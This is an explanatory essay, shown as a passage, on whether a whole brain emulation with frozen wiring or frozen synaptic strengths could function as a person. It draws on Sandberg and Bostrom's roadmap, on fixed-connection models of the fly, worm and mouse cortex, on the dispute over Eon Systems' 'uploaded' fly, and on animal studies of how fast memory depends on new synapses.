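# Whether a brain emulation with frozen wiring could function as a person

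## What does it mean to freeze an emulated brain's wiring?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. The usual plan is to preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, image every slice under a microscope, trace the cells and their connections through the images, and run a program that computes what each cell would do from moment to moment. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes these steps in detail. It followed a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and researchers still use its definitions. In *How far are we from human brain simulation*, Muir (2026) wrote for the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, that human brain emulation "might happen in our lifetime".

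A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation has to reach them by the same internal steps as the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly copy the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood event the writer never wrote down, it would most likely invent an answer, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or be unable to recall the event.

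The parts of the brain that matter most here are neurons and the connections between them. A neuron collects signals on branching fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon towards other neurons. The signal usually passes from cell to cell at a synapse, where the axon releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to fire. Synapses that make firing more likely are called excitatory, and most of them sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the dendrite that usually carry one each. According to estimates collected by Zanichelli and colleagues, the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and its folded outer sheet, the neocortex, alone has roughly 164 trillion synapses.

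A brain's wiring is the pattern of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Synaptic strength is how much one neuron's signal affects the next across an existing synapse. Two brains with the same wiring could behave quite differently if their synaptic strengths differed. Both wiring and strengths keep changing in a living brain, but in a frozen emulation at least one of them stays as it was at the moment of the scan.

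### What changes in a brain, and how fast

Brain processes range from those that take less than a millisecond to learning that takes days or years (Linssen and Koene, 2025, *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*).

Electrical activity is among the brain's fastest changes. Spikes come and go in milliseconds, and what a person sees, hears or is about to say depends on patterns of spikes.

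Short-term synaptic plasticity, a temporary change in a synapse's effect caused by its own recent use, is somewhat slower. A synapse that has just fired many times in a row may run low on transmitter and have a weaker effect, or it may release transmitter more readily for a while. One common model treats the synapse as a small store that drains with each spike and then refills. These changes fade over minutes (Deperrois and Graupner, 2020, *Short-term depression and long-term plasticity together tune sensitive range of synaptic plasticity*). Including them would require little extra data, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate at one to three numbers per synapse.

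Long-term synaptic plasticity lasts from hours up to a lifetime, and neuroscientists generally regard it as the basis of learning and memory. Under the best-known rule, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the order is reversed. According to the review *How TRPC Channels Modulate Hippocampal Function*, a synapse physically changes as it strengthens, gaining receptors and a larger spine, and weakening does the opposite.

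Experimenters can often trigger a lasting change in synaptic strength with a few seconds of electrical stimulation, judging by the protocols that *A New Principle for Information Storage in an Enzymatic Pathway Model* compares, although many other protocols need repeated stimulation over minutes or even days. Inhibitory synapses take several tens of minutes to reach a stable new strength, according to *The generation of cortical novelty responses through inhibitory plasticity*. So "minutes to hours" is a fair label for how long a lasting change takes to establish itself, but the process begins much sooner.

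Structural plasticity is change in the wiring itself. Spines in the adult brain can appear or vanish within hours to days, though Sandberg and Bostrom note that most last for months. Whole dendrites also grow, retract and put out new tips over months. The slowest change is neurogenesis, the addition of new neurons, which can happen in a few regions of the adult brain and takes more than a week.

| What changes | Typical timescale | With frozen wiring | With frozen strengths |
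|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical activity | Milliseconds | Continues | Continues |
| Short-term plasticity | Fades within seconds or minutes | Continues | Continues |
| Lasting strength of existing synapses | Sets in over minutes to hours, can last a lifetime | Continues | Stops |
| Spines, synapses and branches | Hours to months | Stops | Stops |
| New neurons | More than a week | Stops | Stops |

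### Frozen wiring and frozen strengths

The table contains two quite different proposals. With frozen wiring, no connections form or disappear after the scan, but existing synapses can still strengthen or weaken permanently. With frozen strengths, those lasting changes also stop, leaving the model with only its electrical activity and short-term plasticity.

Suppose someone tells the emulation a colleague's name in the morning. If only its wiring is frozen, it could in principle store the name by adjusting the strengths of its existing synapses, and use it that afternoon. If its synaptic strengths are frozen too, it keeps the name only as long as ongoing activity or a fading short-term trace can hold it, much as the amnesic patient H.M. lost new facts once his attention moved elsewhere.

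Writers on emulation often say "frozen", "static" or "fixed" without saying what is held fixed. This usage probably comes from machine learning, where freezing a network means keeping its weights, the strengths of its connections, constant. The ambiguity causes confusion about how long a frozen emulation would last. An estimate of minutes and an estimate of days can both be right if the first is for a model with no lasting plasticity and the second is for a model that only lacks new growth.

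A little notation makes the two proposals exact. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain as a system whose state x moves forward in steps:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

Here, I is the input and f is the rule that turns one state into the next. A model is an emulation if it follows the same rule f, allowing for a translation between its variables and the brain's. The state x can be divided into electrical activity, the short-term condition of each synapse, the lasting strength of each synapse, and the wiring. A complete emulation updates all four. An emulation with frozen wiring keeps the wiring as scanned and updates the rest. An emulation with frozen strengths keeps both the wiring and the lasting strengths as scanned.

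By the strict definition, a frozen model is not an emulation, because it follows a different rule from the brain's. But that definition is too strict for any model of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, so two copies with minutely different starting states would diverge anyway. They suggest a softer standard, under which a model's errors only have to stay smaller than the brain's own noise. By that standard, a freeze is acceptable until the missing changes would have altered behaviour by more than noise does. Lasting changes in synaptic strength begin within seconds, so a model with frozen strengths departs from the original almost at once at the level of synapses, whether or not anyone talking to it would notice. How soon a model with frozen wiring departs from the original depends on how soon memory and skill begin to rely on new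 connections.

The border between strength and wiring is also less clear than the definitions suggest. *Bioinspired organic materials for seamless neurohybrid interfaces*, a review, classifies any change in the size or shape of a synapse as structural plasticity. But by the definitions used here, the swelling of an existing spine is a change in strength, so frozen wiring allows it. A synapse can also weaken until it has no effect, in which case it is still part of the wiring even though the connection is effectively gone.

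### Does an emulation need plasticity to count as one?

Zanichelli and colleagues rate the plasticity of brain models on a four-step scale. On the first step, neither the network's structure nor its synaptic parameters ever change. The second adds limited plasticity, such as the short-term kind. The third has "more extensive plasticity", such as the spike-timing rule described earlier, and the fourth has full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections. A model with frozen synaptic strengths belongs on the second step and a model with frozen wiring on the third.

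Zanichelli and colleagues have another scale for what they call the learning horizon, which runs from no learning, through seconds and then days, to years. They do not claim that the steps on the two scales correspond, so that strength changes would give days of learning and only growth and pruning would give years. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since a change in strength can last a lifetime.

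The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the wiring down to the synapse, include different types of cell, represent each neuron as at least a single point, and run at the timescale of spikes. Plasticity, including growth and pruning, is not required, so a model with either kind of freeze could qualify. The requirements are deliberately minimal, and the printed report warns that meeting them does not show how faithful the model is.

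Schons, one of the report's own authors, sets a higher standard in *Building Brains on a Computer*, arguing that any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring due to activity and that no existing model has all the components a viable one needs. The short public summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), likewise includes "how connections change over time" in its definition of a brain emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a still stricter definition, which requires a program to behave "truly as a human" even over long timescales.

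Most of the disagreement between these definitions probably comes from their different purposes. The minimal standard is for classifying present-day research models, for which accurate wiring is already a great achievement. Schons is describing what a working digital brain would eventually need. A frozen emulation of a person would be far beyond anything in a laboratory today, but still incomplete by the standards of people who want the whole brain emulated.

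### What the 2008 roadmap allows

The idea that a short-lived emulation could do without some of the brain's slow changes has a specific source. In a chapter on complications that an emulation might or might not have to include, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss neurogenesis. It happens mainly in a few discrete regions, they write, and not to any great extent in the adult neocortex. Because it takes more than a week, an emulation could probably ignore it, provided the aim is to function faithfully for only a few days and not to show "truly long-term memory consolidation or adaptation". (Consolidation is the process, over hours to years, that turns a fresh memory into a lasting one.)

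This allowance lets a model leave out new neurons for a few days, but it does not extend to freezing all the wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious about spines and dendrites. They say remodelling of these structures is likely to be important to learning and adaptation, even in an adult brain and even if neurogenesis is ignored. They do not say how many days a model could manage without it. By their figures, some spines change within hours but most do not change for months, so most of the scanned wiring would still be accurate after a few days.

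Sandberg and Bostrom's summary table also leaves the matter unsettled. It puts neurogenesis and remodelling in one row and rates them "somewhat likely" to be needed, while it rates short-term plasticity "very likely". In the text, they treat new neurons as dispensable for short runs but remodelling as probably important, so the shared rating is weak evidence about spines in particular. They also call all these estimates informal.

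Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who belonged to the working group behind the roadmap, criticised the document but agreed with the estimates. He told Luke Muehlhauser in an interview that it was not really a roadmap, because it concentrated on acquiring structural data and did not address how to work out what an unknown piece of brain does from its inputs and outputs. But when Muehlhauser went through the table of complications, Koene agreed with every rating from short-term plasticity down to electrical effects between neighbouring cells, including the one for neurogenesis and remodelling. His agreement carries some weight, but the experts are agreeing about a guess that no experiment supports.

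### Why anyone would freeze the wiring

Freezing an emulated brain's wiring would probably save little computing power, even though the brain has trillions of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom write that the computing demands of remodelling "appear small compared to neural activity". A simulator has to update electrical activity many times in every simulated second, while a dendritic spine that takes hours to form needs only occasional updates. Remodelling would also require a model of the geometry and mechanics of the cells, down to each compartment of each dendrite, and Sandberg and Bostrom rate the difficulty of implementing it as medium.

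To let an emulated brain rewire itself, its builders would need to know when and where a spine appears, which axon it connects to, and what makes it stay. Researchers have only some of this knowledge. Koene led the creation of NETMORPH, a program that simulates how neurons grow into circuits during development, but predicting which synapses an adult will gain or lose after a day's work is a different problem.

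A scan cannot show how a brain's wiring changes over time. As Schons explains, wiring data come from slices of dead tissue, so a map of a brain's connections records a single instant. Researchers can watch some individual spines in a living mouse, which is how they measure spine turnover, but they cannot follow a whole circuit that way at the detail an emulation needs. Lasting changes in connection strength are also hard to study. Zanichelli and colleagues observe that these changes unfold over hours to days and involve complex chains of molecular events, which are difficult to monitor in living tissue with enough resolution in time and space. Their public summary lists plasticity among the projects that funders might support, under "exploratory tech", in a tier that starts at around $10 million.

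Given this ignorance, freezing the wiring can be the cautious choice. A wrong rule for growth would gradually alter a correct scan, so the emulation would resemble the person less the longer it ran. The simplest rules for changing synapse strengths carry a known risk of this kind. If a synapse strengthens whenever the two neurons it connects are active together, they become more likely to fire together, which strengthens it further, and modellers have to add stabilising terms to prevent runaway growth. An engineer who did not trust the available rules might reasonably switch them off and accept a brain that was right on the day of the scan and gradually went out of date.

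This argument applies to connection strengths as well as wiring, which complicates the case for freezing only the wiring. Strength changes at least have workable models that reproduce many laboratory results, but it is unknown whether those models would stay accurate over a day of ordinary experience in a whole human brain. Freezing the wiring therefore avoids only part of the problem, because the emulation would still need an accurate model of strength changes.

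Someone who knew how to simulate changes in an emulated brain's wiring might still choose to freeze it. If they want a copy for an hour's work and plan to stop it afterwards, they may not care whether it could have grown a new connection by the following week.

### What it could mean to function as a person

Whether any of this matters depends on what the emulation must do or be. Sandberg and Bostrom list a series of success criteria, from a parts list of the brain to survival of the original person, and five of them are relevant to personhood.

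Level 4 is a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. Level 5 is an individual emulation, whose activity is characteristic of one particular brain and closer to that brain's than to any other's. At level 6a, the emulation can fill a social role and be accepted in it, for instance by doing all the tasks of some normally human job. At level 6b, it has subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had. At level 6c, it continues the original person, so that someone about to be scanned could rationally care about its future as their own.

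"Function as a person" can thus mean doing what people do (levels 4, 5 and 6a), having a mind, or being a certain person. In the interview with Koene, Muehlhauser defined success as level 6a to set consciousness and identity aside. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly set them aside too in 2008, and also left 6a unexamined, because they considered the three highest criteria poorly understood and hard to test.

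A freeze matters at level 4, where the criterion includes long-term adaptation and full-range learning capacity. A model with frozen synaptic strengths plainly lacks both. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that remodelling matters to learning, a model with frozen wiring also fails, though it might fail only slowly, as demands on its existing synapses increase.

Level 5, by contrast, requires the emulation to respond correctly and retain most of the original's memories and skills. A frozen brain should retain them well, because its wiring cannot decay and, if the connection strengths are frozen too, nothing new can overwrite what is there. The comparison with other brains is also undemanding. A model of a woman at forty would presumably resemble her at forty-one more than it resembled her neighbour, even if it had learned nothing in between. It would first make mistakes about recent events,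 since she would know what had happened that week and the emulation might not.

Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions do not require an individual emulation to have full learning capacity. An emulation made from a detailed scan of one brain could inherit that brain's memories and habits while lacking the machinery to add to them. One objection is that the roadmap's diagram ranks level 5 above level 4, so a model that has not reached full learning capacity should not count as an individual emulation at all. But that ranking probably reflects how Sandberg and Bostrom expected progress to go, from a generic human brain to a particular one.

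Whether a frozen emulation could reach level 6a depends on the role and how long it lasts. A translator with a two-page letter to finish needs vocabulary, judgement and enough working memory to finish a sentence. A manager also needs to remember on Thursday what the staff agreed on Tuesday. Frozen strengths might be tolerable for the translator but would be ruinous for the manager, though an emulation with only its wiring frozen could perhaps manage the staff for a while. Length also matters in the hardest version of the roadmap's test, in which outsiders who know the person try to tell whether they are talking to the original or the emulation. A ten-minute conversation about old times would favour the frozen model. A second conversation the next day that referred back to the first would quickly expose frozen strengths.

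No such test reaches levels 6b and 6c. A model might do a job perfectly and have no experience, and whether it was the same person as the original would depend on which theory of personal identity one accepts. Sandberg and Bostrom note that a scan would capture the structure of the tissue but miss the activity in progress, so an emulation would probably wake without memories of the time just before the scan. They do not think this need destroy the person, because people have come back as themselves after comas, and after near-drownings in cold water that stopped their brain activity for a time. These cases suggest that identity can survive in the brain's lasting structure while activity is absent. But the survivors' brains could still change once they woke, so the cases do not show what happens to a person whose brain structure never changes again.

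## What have brain simulations with fixed wiring managed so far?

Researchers already run models of a fly's brain, part of a worm's nervous system, a mouse's cortex and a network with as many neurons as a human brain, all with connections that never change. The fly and worm models produce recognisable behaviour, while the mouse and human-scale models produce only patterns of activity. No published test of these models looked for anything an individual animal had learned.

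| Model | Size | Where the wiring comes from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit-fly brain (2024) | 127,400 neurons, about 50 million synapses | A scan of one fly | Signals for feeding and grooming |
| Worm (2024) | 136 neurons | Published wiring maps, with fitted strengths | Zigzag crawling |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | Nearly 10 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Databases of cells and pathways | Resting activity |
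| Human-scale network (2026) | 86 billion neurons, 100 trillion synapses | Random draws guided by MRI | Resting activity |

### The fruit fly's brain

The fly model is the best tested of these. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built it from a connectome, a map of the neurons and synapses in one female fly's brain. They gave each connection a fixed weight w, equal to the number of synapses in it multiplied by the effect of a single synapse. The weight is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. Every neuron then follows the same two equations:

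dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g is its input. Each spike that arrives adds w to g. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage drops back to rest. Shiu and colleagues took the constants from earlier work on flies, except for the effect of a single synapse, which Zanichelli and colleagues explain was tuned to give a realistic response to sugar.

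These equations never change w, so a synapse has the same effect whether it has been silent or busy. The model therefore lacks even the short-term plasticity that an emulation with frozen strengths would still have. Input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds and voltage with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, so a stimulus leaves no trace after a fraction of a second unless activity keeps circulating in a loop.

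A fly brain model with fixed wiring can reproduce a feeding reflex. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual pattern of connections.

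The researchers then tested the model against live flies by activating 106 types of neuron in turn with optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them had one. The model also produced a new result. A group of taste neurons that researchers had thought attracted flies to food suppressed feeding in the model, except when the sugar was strong. Experiments on flies confirmed both the suppression and the exception.

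Grooming was a more independent test of the model than feeding, which Shiu and colleagues had used to tune it. Flies brush their antennae when something disturbs them. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers this grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses made the grooming neuron fire strongly, and imaging in live flies showed the same thing. The difference was sharper than the synapse counts alone would have predicted, probably because the group with 78 synapses also activates a set of inhibitory neurons.

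Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it includes a screen of 106 neuron types for which always predicting "no effect" on the proboscis would have been right about 87% of the time. Without that screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

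### The dispute over the "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company claims to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), Eon's chief executive called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy".

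The 91% appears to be Shiu's figure for correct predictions with a brain model that had no body. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives no such score for the fly in the video, and its claims are far more modest than the announcement's. Shiu worked on the project, and the brain is essentially his 2024 model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals between this brain and a simulated body with 87 joints. A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon used only a handful of outputs. Some set the direction, one sets the forward speed, and MN9 triggers feeding. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn these signals into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. The virtual fly also has a visual system, but Eon calls the system's activity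 somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, mainly on the grounds that a body with built-in walking controllers can hide the faults of the brain model attached to it. If the model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the controllers still turn it into a normal step. According to Carboncopies, even a random generator or a model of another animal's brain could produce fly-like behaviour through such a body. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at each moment, so reaching the food does not show that the brain model made a decision.

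Eon's description largely supports this criticism. Carboncopies is wrong to call the walking routines "hard-coded", because Eon adapted them from an earlier project's trained controllers, but they are still outside the brain model. Carboncopies wants emulations judged by whether their neurons fire as the animal's do, and Shiu's experiments had already made some of these comparisons for feeding and grooming. The evidence for the fly model therefore comes mostly from the 2024 paper rather than the video.

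The two sides mostly agree about memory. Andregg concedes that the model has no plasticity rules and that the fly "cannot form long-term memories atm". Carboncopies asks whether the upload carries the memories or synaptic weights of an individual, and says that without them it is a generic model. The fly is hard to classify by this test. Its synapse counts come from one animal and may preserve something that animal learned, but its visual system is a different model, trained on a task and built by repeating a standard circuit.

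Andregg also regrets that the original scan covered only the brain, so the team had to guess at its links to the muscles. In June 2026 researchers published a map that may help, which covers the fly's entire nervous system and traces how it interacts with the body (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*).

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its first wiring map in 1986, but there is still no complete emulation. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), models 136 of the neurons and reproduces one kind of movement, a zigzag crawl towards an attractive chemical.

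BAAIWorm is much more detailed than the fly model in other ways. Zanichelli and colleagues describe neurons divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electrical current cross a cell's membrane. The simulated body has 96 muscles and sends sensory feedback to the neurons as it moves. But the builders could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings, and they estimated the others from neurons with similar functions. They also adjusted the synapse strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. These strengths then stay fixed while the simulated worm crawls.

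This fitting makes BAAIWorm a model of worms in general rather than of a particular worm. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Real worms also learn, for instance to seek out a smell that has come with food, but BAAIWorm cannot. It does show that fixed connections can keep a body moving and interacting with its surroundings, which the fly model could not show because it had no body.

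### Mouse cortex and human scale

For larger brains, the main achievement so far has been getting a simulation to run. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with 86 connected regions, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. One second of activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. At that rate, a simulated day would take one of the world's fastest computers about a month.

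The team built the cortex from the institute's databases of cell types and pathways rather than copying the wiring of one mouse, because the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has mapped in full detail is about a cubic millimetre. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond) and detailed sensory input. He also warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

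Simulations with billions of neurons go back more than a decade. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several, including a network of 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer that took about 41 minutes to simulate each second of brain time. At that speed, an hour of activity would have taken over three months.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run so far, which simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The team used MRI scans to set how many neurons to place in each small block of brain and how likely the blocks were to connect. Within those limits, the program drew the individual connections and their strengths at random. The network has no body and performs no task. The team compared a normal version with an epileptic one, whose neurons fired in more irregular clusters.

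They left out plasticity because, they write, there is too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. Leaving it out also helped them fit the network into memory. Since the connections are random and never change, the program can recreate the same synapses from a formula each time a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a smaller test, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about 22% of the original. An emulation of a person could not use this method, because no short formula would regenerate the connections that a particular life had produced.

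The human-scale run shows that a computer can handle as many parts as a human brain has, but it has no bearing on whether a person could function with frozen wiring, because there is no person in the network.

### Why a working reflex says little about a person

Feeding and grooming are good tests of a wiring map because they are much the same in every fly. The connectome came from one fly, and Shiu and colleagues checked their predictions in others, which only works for circuits that flies share. But memories and habits differ between people, so an emulation that got only the shared parts right would be a generic human at best.

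Reflexes also need little memory. When sugar arrives, a signal crosses a few layers of neurons and the proboscis moves. The model does not have to retain information from a minute ago or keep track of a goal while doing something else, and a conversation requires both.

Flies have individual histories that a model could be tested on. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, males remember being rejected by a female, and flies remember how past fights turned out. Even genetically identical flies have their own habits, such as a tendency to turn left, which last for days. A researcher could train a fly, scan its brain and check whether a model built from the scan had the trained response. Frozen wiring wouldn't prevent this, since the model would only need to keep what the fly had already learned. A positive result would be much better evidence about emulating individuals than reproducing another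 reflex, but it wouldn't show whether the model could learn anything new.

### When a model fails, is the freeze to blame?

The failures are just as hard to interpret, because these models leave out so much besides plasticity. For example, the fly model wrongly showed no feeding response when Shiu and colleagues activated a neuron type called Phantom. Phantom is inhibitory, and it probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally holds feeding back. But every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so Phantom had nothing to silence. Giving the neurons some background activity might fix this without adding plasticity.

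Another neuron type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it works through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act beyond the synapse. They disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea neurons, and the flies behaved as if those neurons had been switched off. The model has no neuropeptides, so no change to its synapses could have corrected this error.

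Simulations of the worm have the same problem on a larger scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that none includes neuropeptides, although the worm has more than 300. When researchers activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the rest, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map suggests, partly because neurons also signal outside synapses.

An observer could easily mistake some of these gaps for an inability to learn. A real fly that has eaten its fill responds less to sugar. Eon's fly has almost no internal state, so it might go on reacting to sugar as if it were still hungry. This could look like a failure to adapt to experience, even though the cause would be that the simulated fly has no way to feel full.

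To isolate the effect of freezing the wiring, researchers would have to run the same brain model with plasticity on and off and compare both versions with the animal over hours or days. Nobody has done this for a whole brain, so existing models cannot show whether a frozen emulation would behave plausibly for minutes or for days.

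## How soon do memory and skill depend on new connections?

Animals can learn a place or a danger within seconds by changing the strength of existing synapses. When they practise a new physical skill, extra dendritic spines appear within about an hour, and the number that survive the first week correlates closely with how good the animal becomes. It is much less clear when memory starts to depend on the new spines. Testing this would require stopping new connections from forming while still allowing synapses to change strength, as frozen wiring would. Nobody seems to have done this in a mammal, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers either blocked both kinds of change or only observed them.

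### Learning a place in a single lap

The hippocampus, a brain structure vital for forming new memories of facts and events, contains neurons called place cells. Each one fires when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. Forming a new place field is a simple kind of learning that researchers can watch in a single cell.

Researchers recorded from 27 hippocampal cells while mice ran laps on a treadmill. At first, none of the cells had a place field. Then each cell had a plateau potential, a surge of voltage in its dendrites that lasts a few tenths of a second. The surge happened naturally in 7 cells, and the researchers triggered it in the other 20. On later laps, each cell fired as the mouse approached the spot where its surge had occurred. Natural surges on only one or two laps were enough to cause this.

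The surge strengthens inputs that were active within a few seconds before or after it, a far wider window than the tens of milliseconds in the usual spike-timing rule. In slices of mouse hippocampus, five pairings of an input with a surge roughly tripled synaptic strength. The change stabilized within minutes and lasted as long as the recordings did, up to an hour. A lap on the treadmill took about 15 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to grow and connect new spines before the next lap.

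Place fields also form this way when no experimenter triggers the surge. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, mice explored a track for an average of about 23 laps before a given silent cell acquired its field, which then appeared abruptly in a single lap. An emulation with frozen wiring could therefore learn its way around an unfamiliar building if it had the right rule for changing synaptic strengths. It could not learn this way if those strengths were also frozen.

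Many lasting changes in a synapse's strength begin at its NMDA receptors, proteins that let calcium into the receiving cell. Drugs that block these receptors prevent new place fields from stabilising, according to the review *Synaptic memory and CaMKII*. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Kentros, Hargreaves and colleagues gave rats such a drug (*Abolition of long-term stability of new hippocampal place cell maps by NMDA receptor blockade*, 1998). The rats still formed new place fields, which were stable in the short term but did not last until the next day.

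Synapses also have to weaken for new place fields to last. In *LTD is involved in the formation and maintenance of rat hippocampal CA1*, researchers found this by recording 458 cells from seven rats on unfamiliar tracks and blocking the removal of receptors from synapses. Synapses can still strengthen and weaken when only the wiring is frozen. These experiments therefore suggest that freezing synaptic strengths could cause problems, but they give no reason to think that a mental map of a building needs new spines.

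### A memory that lasts for hours but not overnight

Most lasting memories require brain cells to make new proteins. Zhang, Fukushima and Kida (2011), in *Induction and requirement of gene expression in the anterior cingulate cortex*, gave mice a shock when they stepped from a lit compartment into a dark one. Immediately afterwards, they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making protein. Two hours later, these mice hesitated before the dark compartment for as long as undrugged mice did, but after 24 hours they went in sooner than the undrugged mice. The groups had only seven or eight mice each, but many other laboratories have found the same pattern.

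Memory for where things are can also come to depend on new protein within a day. In *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus*, mice needed no new protein to remember a training session later the same day. But mice given anisomycin, which blocks protein production, in the hippocampus straight after the session had no usable trace of it the next day.

Sometimes the loss comes sooner. In *Differential requirements of hippocampal de novo protein and mRNA synthesis*, Ozawa, Yamada and Ichitani (2017) let rats explore some objects, moved one, and tested the rats six hours later. Normal rats spend more time on the object that has moved. Rats given anisomycin just before or just after the first visit showed no such preference. Rats given it just before the test still noticed the change, so the drug was not simply confusing them.

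Physical skills also need new protein. In *Motor skill learning depends on protein synthesis in motor cortex after training* (2004), rats had great difficulty learning to reach for food when they received anisomycin in the motor cortex right after training. The drug cut protein production there by 84%. In *Protein synthesis is essential not only for consolidation but also for maintenance*, rats had one trial a day for three days on the rotarod, a turning rod on which they had to keep their balance. Nine rats that received anisomycin immediately after each trial learned the skill less well and retained it less well on days 5 and 6.

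The effect also depends on how well the animal knows the skill. *Gradual consolidation of skilled sequential movements in primary motor cortex*, published in January 2026, tested monkeys on practised movement sequences. Blocking protein production in their motor cortex harmed performance, but less after long training. The researchers suggest that each practice session may make the stored skill unstable until the brain stores it again, so even a familiar skill may need some plasticity while it is still improving.

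Strengthened synapses need new protein, as new synapses do. After a mouse learns to fear a place, the hippocampal cells involved gain synapses, and signals at their synapses grow stronger. A protein blocker given after the training prevents both changes, according to *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*. If the mouse has forgotten by morning, the absence of either change could be the reason, so these studies don't establish that strength changes carry a memory for some hours and new connections then take over.

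The drugs also damage more than recent memories. In *Functional Organization of Adult Motor Cortex Is Dependent upon Continued Protein Synthesis*, injections into rats' motor cortex erased the map of which spots move which parts of the forelimb. Synapses became fewer and smaller, and the rats became clumsier at skilled movements.

A memory that an animal cannot recall is not necessarily gone. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes an experiment on mice that had received anisomycin after fear training. The mice seemed to have forgotten the danger. But the researchers had made the neurons that were active during training sensitive to light, and when they used light to activate those neurons, the fear came back. Some of the memory had evidently survived without the usual strengthening,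 although ordinary reminders no longer triggered it.

Animals given anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, forget overnight. An emulation with frozen wiring would not necessarily do the same, because the strength of an emulated synapse is a number that stays in the computer's memory, without any protein, until some rule changes it. The emulation would forget only if the missing proteins matter mainly because they build new connections, and the drug studies cannot show whether they do.

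### New spines within the hour

Researchers can watch spines come and go by making some of a mouse's neurons fluorescent and repeatedly photographing the same stretches of dendrite. In *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009) did this while mice learned to reach for a seed with one forepaw. Within an hour of the first training session, the mice had grown new spines equal to 10.6% of the number seen the day before, compared with 4.7% in untrained mice. Many researchers had previously assumed that the motor cortex takes days to rewire noticeably.

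The extra growth accompanied learning rather than exercise. Mice that reached for a seed too far away to grasp did not grow extra spines, and neither did five mice that kept trying for days but never learned the task. Among successful mice, those that grasped more seeds in the first session grew more spines. Most of the mice were adolescents, but adults learning the task for the first time also formed and lost more spines than untrained adults over four days.

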